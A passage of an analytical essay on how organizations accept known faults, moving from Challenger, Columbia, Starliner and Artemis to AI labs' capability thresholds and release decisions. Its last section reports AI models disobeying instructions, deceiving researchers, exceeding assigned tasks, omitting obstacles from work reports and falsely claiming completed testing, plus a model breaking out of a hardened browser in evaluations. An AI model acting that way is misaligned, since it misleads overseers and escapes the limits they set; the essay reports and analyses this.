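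Vaughan reported that the Columbia investigators had looked at other technical problems from the same period and found that NASA had stopped launches to fix them. Before Challenger, NASA had similarly delayed STS-9 over a suspect nozzle. The budgets, culture and reporting structure were the same in these cases, so they cannot by themselves explain why NASA accepted some problems and fixed others. The difference may lie in the warnings, since a fault that is obvious, new or easy to fix is harder to get used to than one that appears irregularly and seems to go away. This fits Vaughan's account of mixed and routine signals, but it gives the details of the technical problem a larger role than people usually do when they cite her work.

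Vaughan later studied air traffic control in *Dead Reckoning* (2021). A biographical note with an article by Vaughan (2024) calls the book her "negative case" because it examines how the system gets things "(mostly) right". This partly answers the objection, but one successful system cannot show which of the many differences between air traffic control and NASA matters. One difference is that controllers learn much sooner than Shuttle engineers did whether a decision was safe.

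### How the term has spread

People now use "normalization of deviance" for almost any bad habit that a workplace tolerates. Short summaries of Vaughan's book also tend to change its meaning. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for hospital staff, attributes the accident partly to a "tendency toward secrecy" in separate parts of the organization. Vaughan argued nearly the reverse, that information got lost even though people were not trying to hide it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26) describes the concept as a process in which departures from safety protocols become ingrained. But in Vaughan's account of Challenger, the engineers followed the protocols while accepting departures from the joint's expected performance.

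If workers skip a safety check, a manager can enforce the rule. Enforcement would have done much less about O-ring erosion, because it was being approved in the official reviews. The group needed someone to question its standard, preferably someone who did not depend on the group for information.

Vaughan is partly responsible for the broad use of the term. She suggested that it might apply to failing marriages, to social workers who overlook abuse in foster families, and to changing attitudes toward sex, and called the process "part of all change". An engineer cannot use a concept that broad to tell which changes are dangerous. Her narrower account of the boosters is more useful because it identifies signs that an outsider can look for in the records, such as a limit that engineers set only after the damage appeared, an acceptance that cites earlier acceptances, and a written reason for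 flying that does not explain the fault.

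## Experiments on how near misses change judgments of risk

Vaughan followed one group of engineers and managers through years of reviews. Other researchers have run experiments on how near misses change people's judgment. Whether the participants judged badly depends on what they should have concluded, and for the Shuttle some of that can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### What a run of safe flights can prove

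The Shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a vehicle. Suppose that every flight had the same chance of loss, p, and that one flight's outcome did not affect another's. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was then (1 − p)^24. A high value of p would make such a record surprising, and statisticians often draw the line where its chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

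p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The record of safe flights was good evidence against a risk above 12 percent per flight, but not against a risk such as 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of safe flights gives nearly the same upper limit.

The relevant count for foam is much smaller. Foam is known to have come off the left bipod ramp six times before Columbia's last flight, and NASA had noticed only four of those losses at the time.

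| Safe outcomes | Number | Highest risk consistent with the record (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Flights before Challenger's last | 24 | 12% per flight |
| Flights between the two accidents | 87 | 3.4% per flight |
| All earlier losses of ramp foam | 6 | 39% per loss |
| Earlier losses that NASA had noticed | 4 | 53% per loss |

These are upper limits. The true risks may have been far lower, but 24 safe flights were not enough to show that. NASA had a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights if the risk was about 1 in 100, as the working engineers estimated, and almost a 100 percent chance if it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. The record therefore gave little reason to prefer management's figure. To support that figure at the same level of confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or a launch every day for 820 years. Even in Russian roulette,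 which Feynman used as a comparison, a player who spins the cylinder before each shot has a one-in-three chance of surviving six shots.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. None of the 24 flights had launched with a joint colder than 53 degrees, so the record put no upper limit on the risk at 31 degrees.

### When a near miss should raise the estimate

Counting only lost vehicles leaves out the burned O-rings before Challenger and the fallen foam before Columbia. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History for Lessons*, a paper in NASA's archive, warns that a program with several near misses can look more reliable on a simple pass/fail record than a consistently healthy program with one unusual failure.

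A near miss is evidence about both how often a dangerous event happens (q) and how often that event ends in disaster (r). The risk per flight is q × r. When a ramp loses foam and the orbiter lands safely, the landing is a reason to lower the estimate of r, but the foam loss is a reason to raise the estimate of q.

An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the ramp sheds foam on one flight in 1,000, and see a 10 percent chance that it does so on one flight in ten. They know nothing about r, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their average estimate is 1.1 percent for q and 50 percent for r, which puts the risk of losing the orbiter at about 0.5 percent. Then a flight loses foam and lands safely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the estimate of q to 9.2 percent and lowers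 that of r to 33 percent. The estimated risk is now about 3 percent, nearly six times the earlier figure.

If the engineers had already known that the ramp shed foam on one flight in ten, they would have learned only about r from the same flight, and their estimate should have fallen from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. A near miss should raise the estimate when engineers had thought the event rare or impossible, or when it is worse than they had predicted. That was true of the first eroded O-ring in 1981, the first ramp loss in 1983 and the nozzle ring on 51-B. Further near misses of a familiar kind can reasonably lower the estimate, but slowly. By January 2003 the ramp had lost foam on six of the 71 flights with usable pictures. Starting from the same ignorance about r, those six safe landings would lower the estimate of r to one in eight, for a risk of about 1 percent per flight from this cause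 alone. Using only the four losses that NASA had noticed gives almost the same result. The figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, but it shows that someone could count every safe landing in NASA's favor and still reasonably be worried.

### Rating a manager by the outcome

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, defined near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. They suspected that organizations learn little from such events because people count them as successes. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager received about the same rating after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

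The participants seem to have judged the managers by how their missions ended. They rated the manager whose mission failed differently from the other two, although the failure and the near miss were both signs that a manager had taken a risk. If the three decisions were equally good, a judge who ignored luck would have given all three managers the same rating.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had 20 undergraduates judge 15 medical decisions, and they rated decisions higher when the patients did well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people after registering their analysis plan. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70,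 but 8 percent of patients died from it. Participants then learned that the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision to operate.

People who read that a medical decision had turned out well rated it higher by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or his physician had made it. This is a large difference relative to the spread of the ratings. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error. The original study found smaller differences, of 0.21 to 0.53. One likely reason is that its participants saw both versions of a case, and some remembered and repeated their earlier rating.

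This is strong evidence for outcome bias in general. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also records the attempt as successful. But outcome bias does not appear in every setting. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, a preprint, repeated a study in which chance outcomes had affected how ethical people thought a decision was, and its main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result.

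Neither replication included a near miss. Aiyer and colleagues compared success with outright failure, so their result supports only half of what Dillon and Tinsley reported. The other half, that people treat a near miss like a success, is based on finding no clear difference between two ratings. It is harder to show that two ratings are the same than to show that they differ.

### Choosing a risk after a near miss

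In Dillon and Tinsley's other studies, participants made a choice themselves. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement reproduces the screens from one study, in which everyone saw the same failure data and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. In another task, students entered daily operations on a computer, saw estimates of wheel damage and could earn payoffs. People who had information about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option and felt that the risk was lower.

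Participants may have had a good reason to feel safer, since someone who reads that earlier missions came through safely could sensibly decide that the failure data are too pessimistic. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not fully account for the results, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The two researchers guessed that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while a probability estimate comes from applying rules.

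If that is right, asking managers to estimate the probability of failure may not reveal the problem, because a manager could give the same estimate as before and still accept a risk he would once have refused. But the explanation about associations is a hypothesis, and the experiments mainly support the finding that people chose more risk.

Research on hurricanes gave similar results. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argued that learning about an earlier near miss can lower people's sense of danger too far and make them less likely to take precautions. Occupational Health & Safety reported in *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

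### Escapes and close calls

A near miss can make people complacent or make them act. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tried to explain when each happens. They limited the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that someone averts by a heroic last-minute effort. Their scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm.

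The researchers found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later dangers and took more risk, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In an account on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, they called the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". One of their examples is a house that survives a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had stood somewhere else.

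Neither interpretation is always correct. In the foam example above, the first loss should have alarmed the engineers, while a tenth similar loss might have reassured them a little. But if people decide differently only because the same event is described differently, at least one of their decisions does not follow from the evidence. NASA described foam losses as escapes, using terms such as "in-family" and "turnaround issue", while Boisjoly's "jump ball" described a close call.

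In a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* found that 106 students, about a quarter, had had a near miss or close call on a farm in the past year. Most of these 106 rated the risks of farm work as high, from 78 percent for livestock to 91 percent for general risks to themselves. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments, because these students had already decided that the events were close calls, and anyone who had shrugged off a similar event might not have reported it. The survey also cannot show whether the close calls or the worry came first, since students who do more dangerous work may have more close calls and better reasons to worry.

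An organization might therefore learn more from near misses if it got people to recognize them. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, studied whether messages from the organization could help people do so. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined the broader idea that observers recognize near misses more readily in a climate for safety. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* connected this work to Columbia, where the accident board had blamed NASA's safety climate for the agency's failure to see foam loss as a near miss.

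Safety messages may be less effective in a real program, where staff also infer priorities from budgets and launch dates. NASA had told its staff for years that safety came first. After STS-112, the film analysts recognized the foam loss as a problem, but their managers had the authority to classify it differently.

### What airlines learned from near misses

Field data can show whether organizations behave like the people in the experiments. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied commercial airlines in the United States, where the risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. With so few accidents, further progress depends on learning from smaller events.

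Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses they improved only where there were obvious signs of a major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Peter Madsen, the study's lead author, told the newspaper that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry did, but that ones they considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

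This fits the experiments, because airlines also seem to have learned from events that looked like close calls and ignored those that looked like escapes. But the comparison is loose. The official aviation definition quoted by Georgetown University covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety, including faults that a crew or backup system handled as intended, without luck. Airlines also were not randomly assigned to have accidents, as participants in an experiment would be, so something else that changed after an accident could explain part of the improvement.

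The airlines may also have been right to ignore the benign events. To show that they were wrong, researchers would need evidence that those events led to accidents more often than the airlines assumed. Looking back from an accident cannot provide that evidence. The risk consultant Peter Sandman points out in *Interpreting Near Misses* that after every serious accident, experts, officials and journalists look for precursors. They usually find some, but the search leaves out similar events that no accident followed.

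### How far the experiments apply to the Shuttle

NASA employees and contractors rated the project manager much as students did, so the Shuttle's managers were probably open to the same bias. It is harder to infer from the experiments how large the bias was in those managers. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared people's responses to hypothetical hurricanes with the effects of real ones and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical ones. People who read a short scenario may therefore shift their judgment more than people who have lived with a problem for years.

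The larger difference is in the evidence. Participants received the failure data, while Thiokol's engineers had to produce theirs from cut rings, test firings and an erosion formula. The engineers also had measurements of damage from every recovered booster, and could have learned much more from these than from a count of near misses.

The experiments fit the senior reviewers better. After 51-C, the Level I review received a chart or two, which held little more information than a participant reads in an experiment. Like participants, the reviewers knew that the flight had ended well and could not easily check anything else. The managers who heard the case for flying after STS-112 were in a similar position, since their slides described no test of what a large piece of foam would do to a wing.

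Each person in the experiments also responded to a near miss on one occasion, whereas the Shuttle's reviewers used each case of damage as a standard for judging the next. An experiment could imitate this by having a group review a long series of flights and set its own limits, but these studies measured individual judgments.

Tinsley has acknowledged that dysfunctional leadership, as well as the more basic psychology she studies, can keep organizations from learning from near misses. A bias about past successes does not explain why Lund, with the whole record in front of him, withdrew his recommendation to delay Challenger's launch, or why Boisjoly and Mulloy, who both knew what had happened to the rings on 51-B, disagreed about whether the next ones would hold.

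## Later spaceflights flown with known damage or faults

Studies that start from a disaster leave out decisions to accept a known fault when the flight ended safely. NASA has launched crews with known faults several times since 2003 without losing anyone. Some of those decisions were much better than others, and a fair way to compare them is by what the engineers knew before launch.

### Foam on STS-114 and STS-121

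After Columbia, NASA removed the foam bipod ramps from the external tank and used electric heaters to keep ice off the fittings. Discovery launched on 26 July 2005 on STS-114, the first mission with the redesigned tank. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing just under a pound came off the tank's protuberance air load (PAL) ramp, a long ridge of foam that shielded pipes and cables from the airflow. The piece missed the orbiter.

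Managers had considered the PAL ramp before the flight and left it in place, partly because it had rarely lost foam. They had made a similar argument about the bipod ramp after STS-112. A month before launch, an outside task group told NASA that the agency had not fully met the accident board's recommendation to stop the tank from shedding debris, but NASA flew anyway. After the foam loss, the program manager, Bill Parsons, publicly admitted that leaving the ramp had been a mistake.

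This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year. Inspectors found cracks in the PAL ramp of another tank that crews had filled and drained, so the propellant's extreme cold had probably helped loosen the foam. NASA removed the ramp after wind tunnel tests and calculations indicated that the pipes could withstand the airflow without it. Removing it was a good solution because it worked even if the engineers were wrong about why the foam had come off.

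The tank still had smaller wedges of foam, called ice/frost ramps, over the brackets that held the pipes. These had also shed foam, and NASA had no replacement ready. Before the next flight, STS-121, the program rated the danger from them "probable" and "catastrophic", which on its scale meant roughly that engineers expected a disaster at some point in the program's life. At the readiness review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, still NASA's safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded that they opposed launching. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them.

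Griffin argued that he was risking the orbiter more than the crew. The astronauts could now inspect the heat shield in orbit, and if they found serious damage they could wait on the space station for another shuttle. He also thought a long delay would squeeze the remaining flights into too little time before the fleet's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese still wanted new ramps, but they accepted that the crew could take refuge on the station and did not appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and came back without serious damage. NASA introduced redesigned ice/frost ramps in 2008.

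The rescue plan was an improvement on 2003, when NASA had none, but the rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of foam on its tank. Griffin's argument about the schedule deserves some suspicion, although he made it openly, so his critics could answer it at the time. NASA also kept its alarming rating for the ramps instead of softening it. The rating covered the rest of the program, so one safe flight was almost no evidence against it.

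### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the space station, as SpaceX's Crew Dragon does. Small thrusters on its service module, which it discards before re-entry, steer it in orbit. On the first of its two uncrewed test flights, in December 2019, a clock error made Starliner fire these thrusters far too often and ten failed, as NASASpaceflight (2026) reported. Three failed on the second flight, in May 2022.

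NASA's review of the 2019 flight concentrated on two software errors and a loss of communications, which NASA listed as the three main anomalies, rather than on the thruster failures. The clock error had overworked the thrusters, which made it easy to regard their failures as a side effect. Thrusters failed again on the second flight even though the clock worked, which should have cast doubt on that explanation. Foust's *Boeing’s commercial crew vehicle is finally (almost) ready for crew* quoted Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, as seeing no reason not to proceed to a flight with astronauts.

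Investigators whom NASA appointed in 2025 found that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", the investigators wrote. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, said that the reviews of the earlier flights had often stopped at the direct cause or left a problem as an "unexplained anomaly".

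Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the space station, five of the capsule's 28 thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward or steer properly. Controllers got four of them working again, and the capsule docked. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the propulsion system also leaked during the mission, according to SpaceQ (2026). Shortly before launch, engineers had discovered that the system lacked the backups NASA required for the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit, a fault that dated from early development.

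NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap* described ground tests that summer suggesting that Teflon seals in the thrusters had heated up, bulged and blocked the propellant. This mechanism was plausible but gave no reliable limit on further use. The Space Review quoted Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, as saying, "We just don't know how much we can use the thrusters." Bowersox left the crew on the station because there was no such limit, whereas Mulloy had justified launching with an O-ring limit that past flights happened to support.

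Starliner landed safely in September 2024 without Wilmore and Williams. They would presumably have survived the trip, but that does not show that NASA was too cautious. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module failed from an unrelated cause, leaving only one other thruster that could control the capsule in that direction. If that one had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said the failure confirmed that the decision to return the capsule without them was wise, according to The Spokesman-Review. However, nobody knew about the crew-module fault when NASA made the decision, which was already sound without that evidence.

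Some of the people who doubted Starliner that summer told the investigators that they felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared opposing the program's position to "pushing a rock uphill", and others remembered yelling in meetings. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it had seen and heard no evidence of reprisals against people at NASA who raised safety concerns. Both accounts can be true, since people may stop objecting just because nobody listens.

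Those who doubted Starliner prevailed, and the astronauts did not return in it. Charlie Precourt, a member of the safety panel, said that other NASA groups had disagreed with the commercial crew program about bringing the astronauts back in Starliner, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reported. But nobody declared a mishap during the flight. Doing so would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only in February 2026. The milder label left the problem with the people who wanted to fly, as the "action" label had done with the foam loss after STS-112.

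The investigators also described years of schedule pressure. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. They said NASA's wish to have two companies flying crews had also made the program more willing to accept risk.

These judgments all came after the thrusters had failed, and Isaacman could criticize the earlier decisions more easily because he had not made them. The heat tests from before 2019 are better evidence because they show what NASA could have known before the thrusters failed.

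By 28 September 2026, NASA could attribute the thruster problems to heat combined with features of the design. Boeing has changed the service module to keep the thrusters cooler. The next flight will carry no crew and could launch in December 2026 or January 2027. NASA plans to redesign the thruster valves after that flight and to put astronauts aboard again by 2028.

### Orion's heat shield

Orion is the capsule NASA built to take astronauts to the Moon. Its heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off in 103 places, which engineers had not predicted.

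The heat shield was damaged because the heating was too gentle during part of the reentry. Orion used a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and then coming down again, which lets the capsule fly farther and choose its landing spot more precisely. Between the two dips, the heating eased and charring slowed, but the hot Avcoat kept producing gas. Where the material was not permeable, the gas could not escape, and its pressure cracked the char. NASA explained that engineers had tested the skip maneuver on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. Those rates produced a porous char that let the gas out, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

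NASA had kinds of evidence for this explanation that it never had for foam or O-rings before the accidents. Engineers reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, which blasts material with very hot gas, under conditions copied from the Artemis I re-entry. They ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns and took about 200 samples from the returned shield. A few areas of that shield had been permeable from the start, and none of them had cracked. The permeable and impermeable areas had gone through the same re-entry, so comparing them was close to a controlled experiment. An independent team reviewed the work for three months and agreed about the cause.

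The shield for Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, had the same impermeable Avcoat. NASA considered replacing it but decided to keep it and shorten the distance Orion could fly during re-entry, so that the shield would spend less time in the temperature range where the cracks had formed. This reduced NASA's flexibility over where to land. Separately, NASA slightly changed the design of the bolts between the crew and service modules, which had melted unexpectedly, and added thermal protection, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

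Not everyone thought this was enough. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reported that Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist who had flown on STS-114, compared the flight to Russian roulette. He argued that NASA still could not predict when cracks would start or how they would spread. Dan Rasky, another veteran NASA heat-shield expert, thought that a shield losing chunks was already close to failing even if the capsule survived, which is essentially Feynman's argument about the cracked bridge.

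In January 2026, Isaacman had engineers go through their evidence with critics and reporters. The evidence included an analysis of what would happen if large sections of the shield failed completely, in which case the engineers expected the structure underneath to protect the crew. Nobody had done such an analysis for Columbia's wing before it flew. Camarda still disagreed after the meeting. NASA answered the public objection but did not make the change the critics wanted.

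Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026 with four astronauts aboard. NASA found nine spots of char loss on the heat shield, fewer than a tenth as many as on Artemis I. The safe landing alone is weak evidence, since Artemis I also landed safely and NASA said a crew aboard it would have been fine. The lower count is much better evidence, because engineers had correctly predicted that a shorter re-entry would reduce the damage.

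Camarda's technical point still partly holds after the flight. The design allowed for no spots, the nine that appeared varied in size, and counting them does not establish that NASA can predict how a crack will grow. But the result makes it less likely that the engineers had badly misunderstood the cause. For Artemis III, NASA has made the Avcoat more uniformly permeable, which addresses the cause directly.

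### What separates the decisions

| Case | What the design predicted | What had happened | Cause reproduced in tests before the crew flew? | Limits | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-114, 2005 | No dangerous debris | The PAL ramp had occasionally lost foam | No | Tightened at the bipod, unchanged at the PAL ramp | Outside group said the debris recommendation was not fully met; NASA flew |
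| STS-121, 2006 | No dangerous debris | STS-114 lost PAL ramp foam; ice/frost ramps had also shed foam | Partly | Tightened by removing the PAL ramp; ice/frost ramps unchanged | Safety chief and chief engineer objected on the record; administrator overruled them |
| Starliner, 2024 | Thrusters would stay within their qualified temperatures | Thrusters failed on both earlier flights | No | Loosened by accepting heat beyond the qualified range | Discouraged during the mission, but the crew did not return in Starliner |
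| Artemis II, 2026 | Char would wear away gradually | Chunks broke off in 103 places | Yes | Tightened by shortening the re-entry | Camarda and others objected publicly; NASA answered but kept the shield |

Every crew in the table survived, so we cannot use survival to judge which decisions were sound. The decision to fly Artemis II was the best, because engineers had reproduced the fault and changed the flight to avoid the conditions that caused it. The decision to launch Starliner with a crew was the worst, because its thrusters had failed twice and NASA flew without establishing whether heat was the cause, as tests had suggested.

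STS-121 is harder to judge. NASA had removed the part that shed the largest piece of foam, but it knowingly left others that its own engineers considered dangerous. I think the decision was defensible only because the crew could have waited for rescue on the space station.

If foam from an ice/frost ramp had destroyed Discovery in 2006, Griffin's decision to launch would have looked reckless, even though the information and reasoning behind it would have been the same.

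Careful decisions can also end in a loss. The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia. If the risk of losing an orbiter was 1 in 100 per flight, as working engineers had estimated in the 1980s, there was about a 20 percent chance of losing at least one more even if nobody made another careless decision. After such a loss, investigators would still have found documents accepting known faults, and they would have had to judge whether the reasons for accepting them were good at the time.

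Dissent does not distinguish the cases either, since somebody objected or raised doubts in all four, and the objectors were not always right. It matters more whether the decision-maker heard the objection and had to answer it. Griffin heard O'Connor and Scolese directly, but Aldrich did not hear from Thiokol's engineers before Challenger's launch.

The uncrewed Starliner flight should provide a test like the one on Artemis II. Boeing's changes are supposed to keep the thrusters cooler, and engineers can compare the measured temperatures with their predictions. If the thrusters overheat again, a successful docking won't show that the changes worked.

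## AI test results near a danger threshold and the pressure to release

Companies that build large AI models also have to decide whether to release systems whose limits they do not fully understand. Before a release, they test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and compare the results with a threshold they have set. Sometimes the result falls just short of the threshold, or the testers cannot tell whether the model has crossed it. Meanwhile, competitors are releasing their own models.

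### How a threshold leads to safeguards

The companies write these limits into safety policies, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its first policy in 2023 on "if-then" commitments to add stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of ability.

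Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new types of weapons. For a CB-1 model, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It also protects the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

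These thresholds measure a model's abilities because risk is harder to measure. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that a limit on risk itself would be more direct, but says that nobody can reliably estimate how likely a future attack is or how bad it would be.

A score just below a threshold, like a partly burned O-ring, raises the question of how much margin is left. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were supposed to show that a model would stay under the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale, roughly the computing power and efficiency of its training. This buffer was the closest thing in the policy to a factor of safety. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in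 one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). The reason was honest, but without the buffer, a score below the threshold no longer implied any particular distance from it.

Google DeepMind's policy has a different kind of buffer, an alert threshold on its early-warning tests. When a model reaches it, the company has to draw up a response plan, which may include pausing development. This makes people act while there is time, but they still have to judge whether the model has reached the dangerous level.

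### Releases where doubt led to caution

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it now requires for CB-1 models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better on important tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic could not rule out the need. Its policy allowed it, in Anthropic's words, to "err on the side of caution". On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, unresolved doubt had counted in favor of launching. Caution was fairly easy for Anthropic, though, because it had begun preparing the safeguards before Opus 4 was ready and did not have to choose between them and the launch.

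OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had activated the safeguards anyway. They included refusing suspicious requests and having experts review the ones its systems flagged.

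The test scores alone do not explain OpenAI's decision. According to ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI may have become less willing to accept doubt or worried about the agent's new access to tools, which its own report listed as a source of new risks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had come to its conclusion about Astra the night before, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

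By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubt (Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026)).

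New evidence led OpenAI to give Astra a worse rating, whereas in the O-ring reviews it kept leading to more reassuring language. OpenAI still released Astra, but it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group and relied on several layers of safeguards for everyone else. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection therefore depends on how often the other layers also fail on the roughly one request in 12 that Astra does not refuse.

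Later that month OpenAI canceled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. The launch was canceled because of the model's behavior, not a capability threshold. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

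OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). It was the first released model that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. However, OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the shelved version.

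### Rulings that came down to judgment

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution doubles the pace of progress. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that the decision required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Publishing the report was a sensible response to a doubtful decision, because its analysis did not depend on the decision being right.

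In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model yet in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave two reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed the research threshold. The first was that staff had used it heavily and it did not seem close to replacing them. In one case it claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. The second was that its score on a general index of ability was about as far above the historical trend as the score of the previous top model, Mythos Preview.

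The argument from the trend is reasonable, but it rests on only two models. If AI were accelerating its own development, the gap above the trend should widen, while a steady gap suggests a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Staff are well placed to judge whether a model can do their jobs, but they also work for the company that wants to release it, and an outsider can't check their judgment the way Feynman checked the "factor of three".

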